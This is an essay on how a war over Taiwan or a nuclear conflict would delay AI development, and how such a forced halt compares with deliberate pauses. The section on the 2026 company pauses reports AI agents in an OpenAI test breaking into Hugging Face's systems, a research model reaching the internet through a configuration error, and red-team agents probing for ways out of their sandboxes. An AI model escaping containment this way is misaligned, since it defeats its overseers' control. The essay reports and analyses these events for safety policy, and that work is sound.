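China began a large, unannounced naval exercise in the western Pacific in the second half of October. Officials in Taipei called it "silent intimidation" meant to pressure Taiwan and other governments before international meetings, according to AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026). Toyo Keizai's *中国軍100隻超が台湾周辺･西太平洋で｢領域拒否｣の軍事演習を展開* (2026) counted more than 100 ships and judged the exercise larger than Justice Mission 2025, China's drill around Taiwan the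 previous December. But Yang concluded in *What China's Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn't* (2026) that it was probably several overlapping operations rather than one coordinated exercise. If so, the number of ships is weaker evidence that China was rehearsing a single large campaign.

A smaller exercise was closer to practice for an invasion. Throughout November, Chinese forces in Dacheng Bay, about 280 kilometres from Taiwan's main island, joined civilian barges and other ships into a floating bridge some 800 metres long. Antena 3's *Imagini din satelit dezvăluie că China testează o nouă metodă de debarcare*, relaying a Reuters report, describes satellite images of the bridge. Ships of this kind could let China land heavy equipment without a port. A senior security official said the exercise was routine, though later in the year than usual, and was meant as practice for seizing small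 islands quickly.

Taiwan's defence ministry detected 30 Chinese aircraft, including bombers, on 27 November, the day before local elections. ABC Color's *Taiwán detecta un repunte de la actividad militar china* (2026) reports that 26 of them crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait, an unofficial boundary. China hadn't been a campaign issue, although Taiwan's government accused Beijing of financing some candidates.

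Taiwan's ruling Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which rejects China's claim to the island, won 10 of the 22 top local posts, up from five in 2022. The Kuomintang, which favours closer ties with China, won 11. Ha (2026), in *China & Taiwan Update, December 1, 2026*, thinks the result makes a DPP victory in the 2028 national elections more likely. That could persuade Beijing that Taiwan will never join China voluntarily. But Beijing would still have reason to wait, because Xi probably wants a fourth term at the Communist Party congress in autumn 2027, and a failed invasion before then would put it at risk.

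## How long a war would set AI back

A war could set AI back by six months or by 30 years. The length of the delay depends mostly on how long the supply of new AI chips is interrupted and how much progress developers can make in the meantime with the chips they already have.

### How much of the supply is in Taiwan

Estimates of Taiwan's share of the world's most advanced chips run from about 60 to 97 per cent because they count different things. Bloomberg Economics uses 62 per cent, Taiwan's share of factory capacity for the most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory). The research firm SemiAnalysis puts Taiwan's share of advanced capacity at over 90 per cent, and in January 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said 97 per cent of high-end chips came from the island. The low figure probably includes many factories that Intel and Samsung use for PC and phone processors.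 The high figures are the better guide for AI, since TSMC makes virtually all of Nvidia's high-end AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *How the Iran war could derail the AI boom*.

This concentration will last for years. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) collects forecasts from Taiwanese agencies. One agency expects Taiwan to have 61 per cent of the world's capacity for the newest generations of chips in 2029, compared with 16 per cent for the United States, 11 for South Korea, 7 for Japan, 4 for Ireland and 1 for China. Taiwan's economics ministry expects the island to have about 85 per cent of TSMC's advanced capacity in 2030 and about 80 per cent in 2036. Tung, Taiwan's representative in Singapore, has a diplomatic reason to present the island as indispensable. But the 2029 forecast assumes that all new factories open on schedule, and Intel and Samsung have already had delays, so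 Taiwan's share could be higher than forecast.

The ministry made its forecast in January 2026. In July TSMC raised its planned American investment from $165 billion to $265 billion, which would pay for 12 factories and packaging plants, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The American share in 2036 may therefore be somewhat higher than 20 per cent.

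Packaging is at least as concentrated. Tung says more than 90 per cent of advanced packaging remains in Taiwan. Zeng (2026) reports that TSMC's target for its main method of packaging AI chips is 125,000 wafers a month. Construction of TSMC's first American packaging plant was due to start only in 2026, and TrendForce says even that plant would probably send chips to another company for the last step.

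The South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix similarly dominate memory production, making 80 per cent of high-bandwidth memory and nearly 70 per cent of ordinary working memory.

### The time and cost of replacing it

The best-known estimate, from a 2021 report by the Semiconductor Industry Association and Boston Consulting Group, is that replacing Taiwan's contract chipmakers would take at least three years and $350 billion. TSMC's recent projects suggest that three years is possible for a single factory. The company broke ground on its second Japanese plant in October 2025 and expects production in late 2027. Its first Arizona plant took about three and a half years, from 2021 to the end of 2024.

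But TSMC built those plants in peacetime, with help from experienced staff in Taiwan, where 87 per cent of its employees work. It develops each new process there and doesn't expect to make its 2-nanometre chips in Arizona until around 2030, about five years after Taiwan. If the war killed or trapped TSMC's engineers in Taiwan, other countries would have to relearn much of what those engineers know, and rebuilding would take much longer than if many of them escaped.

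The cost has risen since 2021. Under its earlier plan, TSMC would have spent $165 billion to put 15 per cent of its advanced capacity in the United States by 2030, or 20 per cent by 2036. At those prices, replacing the capacity left in Taiwan would cost between $660 billion and $935 billion. This estimate is rough, because some of the money was for packaging and research, and prices would rise sharply if every country tried to buy the same equipment. Still, the sum is not impossible, since the largest American cloud companies planned to spend about $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone.

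Equipment and skilled people are the tighter limit. If TSMC's American factories had 15 per cent of its capacity when Taiwan was lost, and TSMC doubled that capacity every two years, it would need about five and a half years to return to its old output. Samsung and Intel, which together have roughly 30 per cent of the advanced capacity of the three big manufacturers, could shorten this by switching production from phones and PCs to AI chips. But customers would first have to redesign their chips for Samsung's or Intel's factories, which can take a year or more.

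### The economic damage

A rich economy could rebuild faster than a poor one. Bloomberg Economics estimates that a year-long blockade would reduce world output by 5.3 per cent, compared with 9.6 per cent for a US–China war. The blockade would reduce output by 8.9 per cent in China and 3.2 per cent in the United States.

Both estimates combine losses from a chip shortage, disrupted trade and financial markets. The economists trace the chip shortage from the industries that use chips to their suppliers, such as steelmakers that sell to car factories. They do the same for blocked ports and lost exports. If an industry suffers from both the chip shortage and disrupted trade, they count only the larger loss. For markets, they assume a jump in uncertainty similar to the one after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

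The total is sensitive to these choices. If every industry that depends on chips stopped completely, the loss would exceed 15 per cent. But Bloomberg Economics thinks the fighting might last only a few months, and uses a full year partly for simplicity. In 2023, before most of the AI boom, Avril Haines, then US Director of National Intelligence, gave a much lower estimate of $600 billion to $1 trillion a year, which covered only the loss of TSMC's chips.

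These estimates don't measure AI progress, but they matter here because companies would be trying to finance new factories and data centres during a deep recession. Even after chips became available again, AI companies might not be able to afford as many as before.

### What would survive

A war over Taiwan would leave most existing AI chips untouched, and most of them would be nearly new. Epoch AI has estimated that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, about 70 per cent of the stock is less than a year old and 90 per cent less than two. Data centres could therefore keep running for years before many chips wore out.

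Some processors would fail sooner. Meta reported in 2024 that faults in processors or their memory interrupted the training of its Llama 3 model about 200 times in 54 days, on a cluster of 16,384 processors. At that rate, the cluster would lose about 8 per cent of its processors in a year if every fault destroyed one. Many faults can be repaired, so the real loss should be lower, at least while spare parts last.

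Replacing these losses would take little production. If factories outside Taiwan made a tenth as many AI chips as the whole world made in the year before the war, they would add about 7 per cent to the stock. It is therefore reasonable to assume that the stock would stay constant in a war that removed nine-tenths of production. Doubling the stock every year would be much harder, because it would require more chips each year than the whole world made in the year before the war.

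Trained models would survive too, since they are files that companies can copy to other countries in hours. So would published research and models that anyone can download. A war could therefore stop AI from improving without making it less capable than it was when the fighting started.

Governments might take some of the surviving chips. The US armed forces already rent computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a contract worth up to $9 billion. If a government requisitioned half of a developer's chips while the supply of new ones was frozen, improvements in algorithms, at their recent pace, would make up the loss in about eight months. If the government took nine-tenths, making up the loss would take just over two years. The developer could recover much faster if the government later gave the chips back.

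### A model of the delay

Suppose that hardware grows by a factor h each year and algorithms become a times as efficient. The time needed to multiply effective compute by a factor G is

years = ln G / (ln h + ln a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Say that advanced AI requires a thousand times today's effective compute, which is a number chosen only for illustration. If hardware grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the two together grow 15-fold and developers reach the target in 2.6 years. The table shows what happens if a war permanently changes one or both rates.

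| Hardware each year | Algorithms each year | Years to a thousandfold gain | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| × 5 | × 3 | 2.6 | none |
| × 2 | × 3 | 3.9 | 1.3 |
| No growth | × 3 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| Shrinks by 8% | × 3 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| No growth | × 2 | 10.0 | 7.4 |
| No growth | × 1.5 | 17.0 | 14.5 |

The delay depends much more on how quickly algorithms improve than on how quickly old chips fail. If algorithms keep improving threefold a year, even a complete end to hardware growth delays AI by less than four years. If their progress slows to 1.5-fold a year, the delay is more than 14 years.

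The starting rates are close to published estimates. Epoch AI has estimated that the computing power used to train the largest models grows four- to fivefold a year. Its researchers estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given result halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain in efficiency each year.

The growth rate for hardware may not last even in peacetime, because it has come partly from companies giving their largest models a growing share of the world's chips. The total stock of chips has grown more slowly, and TSMC's planned investment for 2026 was only 27 to 37 per cent higher than the year before. If hardware would have grown 3.3-fold a year without a war, a complete freeze would set AI back 3.3 years instead of 3.7.

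The algorithmic rate is even less certain. The 2024 estimate ranged from five to 14 months per halving, so the yearly gain could be from about 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. With hardware frozen, the delay would be more than eight years at the slowest rate and only two at the fastest. Any single figure for the delay therefore depends on an assumed rate, which people usually don't state.

### Why algorithms might slow down too

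Researchers look for better algorithms by training many small models to test ideas, then trying the best ideas on larger models. With no new chips, each experiment takes computing power away from another experiment or from paying customers.

Some methods also help only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues argued in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that most of the measured gains between 2012 and 2023 came from methods whose advantage grows as training runs get bigger. The most important was the transformer, the design behind today's language models. If they are right, part of what looks like independent algorithmic progress depends on increasing the amount of hardware, and that part would stop when the increases stopped.

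A chip shortage could also help algorithmic progress, because researchers who can't buy more chips have a stronger incentive to use their old ones efficiently, as Chinese developers have done under export controls. But those developers could still learn from models that Americans had trained with far more computing power. In a worldwide shortage, nobody would be ahead with better hardware, so there would be fewer discoveries to copy. Algorithmic progress seems likely to slow, but not to stop.

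### A blockade and a conventional war

Few wars would stop hardware growth permanently. If growth stops for some years and then resumes at its old rate, AI ends up behind where it would have been without the war. Each year without hardware growth sets AI back about seven months if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, or about ten months if their improvement slows to 1.5-fold a year.

| Event | Years without hardware growth | Years behind if algorithms keep their pace | Years behind if algorithms slow to 1.5-fold |
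|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade of a few months | 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| War destroys the fabs, quick rebuilding | 4 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| War destroys the fabs, slow rebuilding | 6 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

A blockade could stop Taiwan's factories quickly. The island keeps only about 11 days' supply of liquefied natural gas in reserve, although it could ration electricity and burn more coal. Bloomberg Economics expects the world's chip stocks to run out within weeks. If the factories had stood idle, exports could take months to restart after the blockade ended. A six-month blockade might therefore prevent about a year of hardware growth, but it would set AI back by less than a year.

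A war that destroyed the factories would set AI back several times as far. Karlin's guess of five years is plausible, but it requires both six years of rebuilding and much slower algorithmic progress, as in the table's slow case. If rebuilding took four years and algorithms kept improving at the same pace, AI would be about two and a half years behind.

The table could overstate the delay, because engineers would go on designing better chips while the factories were closed. New factories could start with a later design and make up some of the lost time. The table could also understate the delay, since its figures depend on hardware growth returning to fivefold a year as soon as rebuilding ends. A poorer world, divided into hostile blocs, might never invest that heavily again.

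### A nuclear exchange

After a nuclear war, the delay would depend on how long it took to restore industrial society. Losing nine-tenths of the world's chips would add less than a year once the old growth rates returned. But if neither hardware nor algorithms improved for 20 years, AI would be set back 20 years, however fast it had been advancing before.

An electromagnetic pulse could damage the electricity grid across a large area. Repairs would be slow because utilities order large transformers individually and often wait years for one, even in peacetime. If hundreds failed at once, the factories that make them might have no electricity either. Data centres have backup generators, but usually only a few days of fuel.

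Food could be a bigger problem. Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that smoke from burning cities would block enough sunlight to ruin harvests around the world. In their models, more than two billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia. Most would starve in countries that nobody bombed. China had more than 500 warheads in 2023, according to a Pentagon estimate that Karlin cites, so a US–China war might fall between these two cases.

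Other scientists expect much less cooling. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated fires after a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan and found that little of the smoke would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years. The disagreement matters for AI because undamaged countries could begin rebuilding the chip industry within a few years if harvests mostly survived, but few governments would spend anything on chips if harvests failed for a decade.

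History gives some reason to expect recovery. Davis and Weinstein (2002) studied Japanese cities bombed in the Second World War, including Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and found that most had regained their prewar size relative to other Japanese cities within about 15 years. But those cities had help from an undamaged United States and could buy what they needed from abroad. After a large nuclear war, there might be no country able to give similar help.

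The chip industry would probably recover later than the rest of the economy, because it needs so many specialised suppliers. The speed of its recovery would depend largely on which countries escaped attack. If the war destroyed only American and Chinese cities, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would still have many of the companies that make chip equipment, materials and memory. If it destroyed those countries as well, survivors might have to recreate several industries from books and salvaged machines. Karlin's estimate of several decades is reasonable for a war of that kind, though a smaller exchange might set AI back ten years or less.

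### What it would take to end AI permanently

A war that destroyed every advanced chip factory would not end AI development forever. Older chips, textbooks, engineers and copies of the important research exist all over the world. A surviving country with electricity and a few decades of stability could start again. Researchers were able to discover most of the basic methods behind modern AI with the computers of the 2010s, so the country wouldn't need to match the factories of 2026 before making progress.

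A permanent end would therefore require people to lose this knowledge everywhere, or never again to have the wealth and industry to use it. Human extinction would do that. So might a collapse from which societies never recovered, perhaps because earlier generations had used up the most accessible coal and oil. Karlin thinks a nuclear war would leave survivors, partly because the world's arsenals now have about 5 per cent of the explosive power they had in the 1980s. A lasting worldwide ban could also end AI development, but people would have to choose it.

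### The war over Iran

The war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 is the first large test of how well AI withstands war. Within days, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon said the strikes caused structural damage and disrupted power (Fortune, 2026). Cloud companies normally move work to another site when one fails, but *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) explains that this protection broke down because several sites were damaged at once.

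By August, Iran and the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the region. In CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026), an insurance executive says little can be done to harden such buildings against bombs and drones. Amazon's status page still showed disruption in the region at the time. According to AVDD's *Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a newsletter that compiles press reports, Iran had published a list of 29 technology targets, and in late November one of its officials threatened more strikes on American-owned data centres.

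These attacks weaken the model's assumption that installed chips keep running. A country that wants to slow its enemy's AI can attack data centres cheaply, and Iran has shown that it is willing to. But most of the leading companies' data centres are in the United States, far out of range of Iranian drones. Chinese missiles can reach them, but striking the American mainland would risk a nuclear war.

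Energy prices rose when fighting closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. *Oil back to pre-war levels as Hormuz traffic rebounds* (Ramadan, Morgan and Zengerle, 2026) reported that prices had returned to their pre-war level by 25 June. The peace didn't last, and in November oil cost about $90 a barrel, down from $114, according to UNN's *The Strait of Hormuz may remain a global problem*. Electricity makes up only 2 to 6 per cent of the cost of developing a model, according to Transformer's *How the Iran war might affect the AI industry*, so even a sharp rise in its price does little to slow research. Higher energy prices matter more to chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea, which depend on imported fuel.

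Helium was the more specific danger to chips, because manufacturers use it for cooling and Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until Iranian strikes stopped production there. In March, The Indian Express' *West Asia war has exposed the fragility of our trillion-dollar AI investment* predicted that chipmakers would avoid a crisis by outbidding other customers. CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* reported that there was still a shortage in October, seven months after the strikes. Yet TSMC announced its extra $100 billion of American investment during the shortage, which suggests that it didn't expect a lack of helium to close its factories.

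Investors were less worried than many commentators had expected. Transformer had warned that Gulf governments might invest less in American AI companies if the war lasted for months. By August, insurance for data centres had become very expensive, but the Gulf states were still rich and committed to AI. *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) had argued in May that Iran had failed to end those plans. The leading companies kept releasing more capable models throughout the war, so any delay it caused was too small to see.

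The Iran war isn't over. The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?* reports almost daily attacks on tankers, although Donald Trump called the war "effectively over" in November. A longer war could do more damage.

Even so, the war with Iran is a weak guide to a war over Taiwan. The fighting has been in a region that sells energy and materials to the chip industry but makes no leading-edge chips. Buyers could use their stocks or find other suppliers, and South Korean chipmakers had about six months of helium in reserve when the war began. Nobody has a six-month reserve of Taiwan's AI chips, because customers install them as soon as they arrive. Iran's economy is also a small fraction of China's, so the United States could fight Iran without giving up most of its AI investment.

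The war is better evidence against the broader claim that any major conflict would burst the AI boom by frightening investors. It raised energy prices, closed a vital shipping route and destroyed data centres, yet investment continued. To stop AI, a war over Taiwan would have to cut off the supply of chips or cause a far deeper economic crisis.

### When AI does the research

Karlin makes a five-year delay conditional on war coming before AI substantially speeds up AI research. That condition was easier to meet in May 2025 than it is now. During 2026 the leading companies reported that AI was doing a growing share of their research, although they made these measurements themselves and people still direct most of the work.

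If automated research raised algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year, a thousandfold gain in the model would take 1.8 years without a war. If a war stopped hardware progress but algorithms kept improving at the new pace, the same gain would take three years. The war would then delay AI by only 1.2 years, about a third of the delay calculated earlier.

But automated researchers run on chips too. If the supply of chips stopped and progress fell from tenfold to twofold a year, the same gain would take ten years, and the delay would be more than eight years.

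In *My AI Opinions*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that nobody knows how quickly research would advance with far more talent than computing power. It might fizzle out or accelerate enormously, and he considers this one of the largest gaps in his forecast. Alexander worked on *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo but expects slower progress, partly because he isn't convinced by the argument that a shortage of computing power won't slow algorithmic progress. If his doubt is justified, a war would probably do more damage than Karlin expects once AI leads the research.

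The date of the war also matters because each year without one leaves a larger stock of chips and less progress to make. With the original growth rates, a permanent freeze delays a thousandfold gain by 3.7 years, but a tenfold gain by only about 15 months. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, a war in 2029 would leave developers with about 36 times as much computing power as a war in 2026. Those chips might be enough to finish the work even if the factories in Taiwan never made any more.

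## How a forced halt differs from a chosen pause

Advocates of a pause want time for researchers to make AI safe and for governments to prepare laws and institutions. A war that set AI back by several years would provide that time, but it might also make this work much harder.

### What a deliberate pause includes

MIRI describes a full version of a chosen pause in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, which it calls "off switch and halt". The off switch is the set of laws, institutions and technical tools that governments would need to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. MIRI wants them to build it now, even if they don't yet agree that they should use it. The halt could have three stages. If an AI had escaped its developer's control, governments would deal with that emergency first. They would then impose a pause of months or years while they negotiated something more durable.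 The final stage is a moratorium that might last for decades.

Countries would have to agree on what to ban, which might include running dangerous systems as well as training them. Inspectors would need to know where the world's large stocks of AI chips were and roughly what each was doing. They might monitor a data centre's power use or restrict the connections between its chips. If something looked wrong, they could visit the site or check its computer logs. They would also have to watch more chips over time, because better algorithms would let a violator do dangerous work with fewer.

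MIRI's condition for resuming AI development after a pause is "justified confidence" that it can progress without risking a catastrophe. Development halted by a war would resume when the factories reopened, even if nobody had learned how to control more capable systems.

MIRI acknowledges that the plan mostly leaves open how people should develop AI after the halt, and that a government could abuse the power to shut AI down. The halt may also be impossible to arrange. The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that opposes a pause, argues that rival governments wouldn't trust one another enough to stop or to let foreigners inspect their technology. Even if inspectors caught a powerful country cheating, nobody could force it to comply.

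### The company pauses of 2026

The chosen stops that have actually happened are much smaller.

| Company | What it stopped | How long | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Over |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September | Over |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Still in force |

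In July, AI agents from one of OpenAI's tests broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It used the two-week pause to strengthen its isolated research environments and extend its monitoring. Smaller training runs and work on products continued, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The company's largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause.

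In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on 1 October.

Anthropic's delay is the only one of the three still in force. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress on safety by January. The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that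 it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. Dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees are due to follow. But UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time.

Like MIRI's halt, these pauses give people time for safety work, and Anthropic has set a condition for resuming. But they lack a common limit and reliable outside checks. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) wondered whether Anthropic had already finished pretraining other models and would have moved on to later stages anyway. Another thought an employee would expose a fake pause. Outsiders can't easily settle the question. METR and Redwood Research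 had reviewed OpenAI's safeguards but said they hadn't verified its fixes.

Amodei considers six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Yet the three stops, as currently planned, total less than ten weeks, and other companies kept working through each of them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, asks him whether he would still object if every relevant party took part.

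### How a war could waste the time

Amodei (2026) says in his first essay on the subject, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must use any time they gain wisely. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists his priorities: better-run training and monitoring, alignment, research into what happens inside models, and more reliable testing. Much of this work needs access to the most capable models. In a war, governments would probably classify those models and put them to military use, and outside evaluators could lose access. Some researchers would be fighting or dead, and those still working would find it harder to check results from other countries.

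The Internet Governance Project already worries that treating AI as a weapon against China will put security agencies in control of it. It points to encryption, which the American government classified as a weapon in the 1970s and then tried for decades to keep from civilians. A war would give officials a much better excuse for secrecy.

A forced halt could also make a later pause harder to arrange. MIRI's monitoring is feasible partly because a few companies supply the world's AI chips. If Taiwan's factories were gone and each bloc had built its own chip industry, no small group of suppliers could tell inspectors where the chips went. Armed forces might keep many of them on secret bases. Each side would know the other was rebuilding, and would be tempted to start training as soon as it had enough chips and leave safety tests until later.

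Karlin doesn't expect survivors to use the delay well. He warns of "wasted centuries" in which hardly anyone works on alignment, and adds that when AI becomes possible again, the world may be more ruthless and have fewer resources for safety. His expectation that the delay would last centuries depends partly on his highly contested view that humanity's inherited abilities are declining. Even if that view is wrong, poor, frightened countries could plausibly spend little on AI safety for a decade or two.

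Suppose, for illustration, that making AI safe takes ten years of research at today's pace, and that advanced AI is five years away. A war delays advanced AI by five years but cuts safety research to a quarter of its normal speed during the delay. When advanced AI arrived, researchers would have done the equivalent of six and a quarter years' work, compared with five if there had been no war. A chosen pause of the same length, with research at full speed, would have given them all ten. The war still helps a little in this example, but it would do harm if it also made later developers more reckless, so that ten years of research was no longer enough.

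### Why a forced halt might still help

One advantage of a chip shortage over a treaty is that nobody has to agree to it. If the world's main source of leading-edge chips disappeared, every company that depended on it would have to slow down, including those that would have cheated on an agreement. This is the best answer to the Internet Governance Project's doubts about a pause, though it applies less to countries that make their own chips.

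Some safety research could also continue with little compute. Mathematicians could work on the theory of how AI systems learn goals, and lawyers and engineers could design the inspections that MIRI wants. Researchers could still study what happens inside existing models, which generally takes much less compute than training new ones. Companies may now replace a model within months, but a shortage would give researchers years to study the same one if the government left them some chips.

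The shock might also change people's minds. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war, the two countries set up a hotline and agreed to ban most nuclear tests. The bombing of Hiroshima was a greater shock, but they failed to agree on international control of atomic energy afterwards. MIRI hopes that a smaller AI disaster could build support for a halt, but it warns that people often draw different lessons from the same evidence. The obvious lesson of losing Taiwan would be that a country needs its own chip factories, which has nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. The break-in at Hugging Face did little tangible damage, but it was plainly about AI, and OpenAI announced its first pause about a month later.

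### Whether slow periods produce good safety research

Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that the world had already been through something like a pause and that safety research had gone badly during it. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had nothing close to a general AI to study, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy online and occasionally ran toy experiments. In her view, this work produced little of value and several misleading ideas. She thought researchers make progress by trying a method on a real system, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it. She argued that a pause would limit them to testing on GPT-4 or weaker models, which she thought developers could already align fairly well.

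MIRI's history gives her argument some support, since the institute spent years on theory and turned mainly to policy and communications from 2023. But one of the successes she cites, reinforcement learning from human feedback, comes from the supposedly unproductive period. This method uses people's judgements of a model's behaviour to guide its training, and it helped turn language models into useful assistants. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published an early version in 2017 and tested it on video games and simulated robots. It became much more useful once it could be applied to large language models, so the example also supports her point about testing.

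The years before 2020 weren't really a pause. AI was advancing and the safety field was tiny, so its modest results are weak evidence of what a larger field could do with more time. A halt today would leave researchers with much more capable systems than GPT-4, including agents that have broken out of their test environments, so they would have plenty of real failures to study. MIRI could add that we should expect slow progress if the problem is hard enough to need decades of work, although that doesn't show that decades would be enough.

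Belrose's argument applies more strongly to a war than to a carefully designed pause. Anthropic has delayed one large training run and continued its smaller experiments, so it can still test ideas and correct them. In a war, it would have to compete with the armed forces for the chips those experiments need.

### The overhang problem

Stopping AI development may also make resuming it more dangerous, because an overhang could build up. An overhang is a reserve of unused chips or methods that would let AI improve suddenly once development resumed. Belrose raised this as an objection to proposals that would ban large training runs but let companies keep developing better chips. She expected the computing power that a given sum could buy to double every two and a half years, so after a ten-year pause developers could buy 16 times as much for the same money. If they used it all at once, they would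 skip the intermediate models on which they might have discovered and fixed problems.

The reserve could be much larger if companies also kept buying chips. If the world's stock kept growing about 3.3-fold a year, as it has recently, it would be roughly 390 times as large after five years. Companies probably wouldn't buy that many if they couldn't train new models, but they would still want some to serve customers. A pause could avoid most of the jump by limiting chip production too, or by letting the size of training runs rise gradually afterwards. Belrose doubted that politicians would follow such a careful schedule.

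A war that destroyed the chip factories would prevent most of this reserve of chips from building up. New chips would arrive slowly as each factory opened, so developers would have to increase their computing power in steps. A blockade that only idled the factories wouldn't create a reserve either, but full production could resume within months, perhaps with better chip designs finished in the meantime.

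Researchers could still accumulate improvements that they couldn't try at full scale without more chips. If five of these each doubled the efficiency of a large training run, developers could gain a factor of 32 when the chips arrived. If a government had taken nine-tenths of a company's chips and returned them at the end of the war, the company's computing power would also rise tenfold almost overnight. Later, the rival blocs might build more fabs between them than the world had before, since neither would want to depend on the other again. Destroying the fabs removes the largest part of the overhang Belrose described, but a fast and dangerous restart would still be possible.

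### What follows for planning

The possibility of a setback is a poor reason to do less about AI risk. The earlier estimate was about a 9 per cent chance of a war that sets AI back before it is far advanced. Even if such a war would make all of today's safety work useless, the chance of it reduces the expected value of that work by only about 9 per cent. Most of the work would still be useful, because researchers would start the delay with what they had learned and governments with the plans they had made.

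Someone who takes the risk of war seriously might keep copies of safety research, and of models worth studying, in several countries. They could also design monitoring equipment now, so that governments could install it in new factories during the rebuilding. Domestic rules would help too, because a country that had them before a war could bring them back afterwards. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic rules before there is an international agreement.

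The anthropic argument isn't a reason to relax either. Karlin thinks that if the argument is right, people can't escape what is coming. He recommends a stoic attitude but also tells readers to make contingency plans. If people in most surviving histories worked hard on safety or agreed to a pause, those efforts are part of how they survived.

Supporters and opponents of a pause both have reasons to want to avoid a war. MIRI lists war between great powers among the catastrophes it is trying to prevent, even though its fears about superintelligence might seem to give it the most to gain from a forced halt. Belrose opposes a pause partly because countries that had stopped might be tempted to attack those that hadn't. Karlin says he doesn't consider a war or a pandemic an ideal outcome. Someone certain that AI would soon kill everyone might still prefer a war to no halt at all. But a conventional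 war could turn nuclear, and if it didn't, the danger from AI would probably return within a few years, when the new factories opened.
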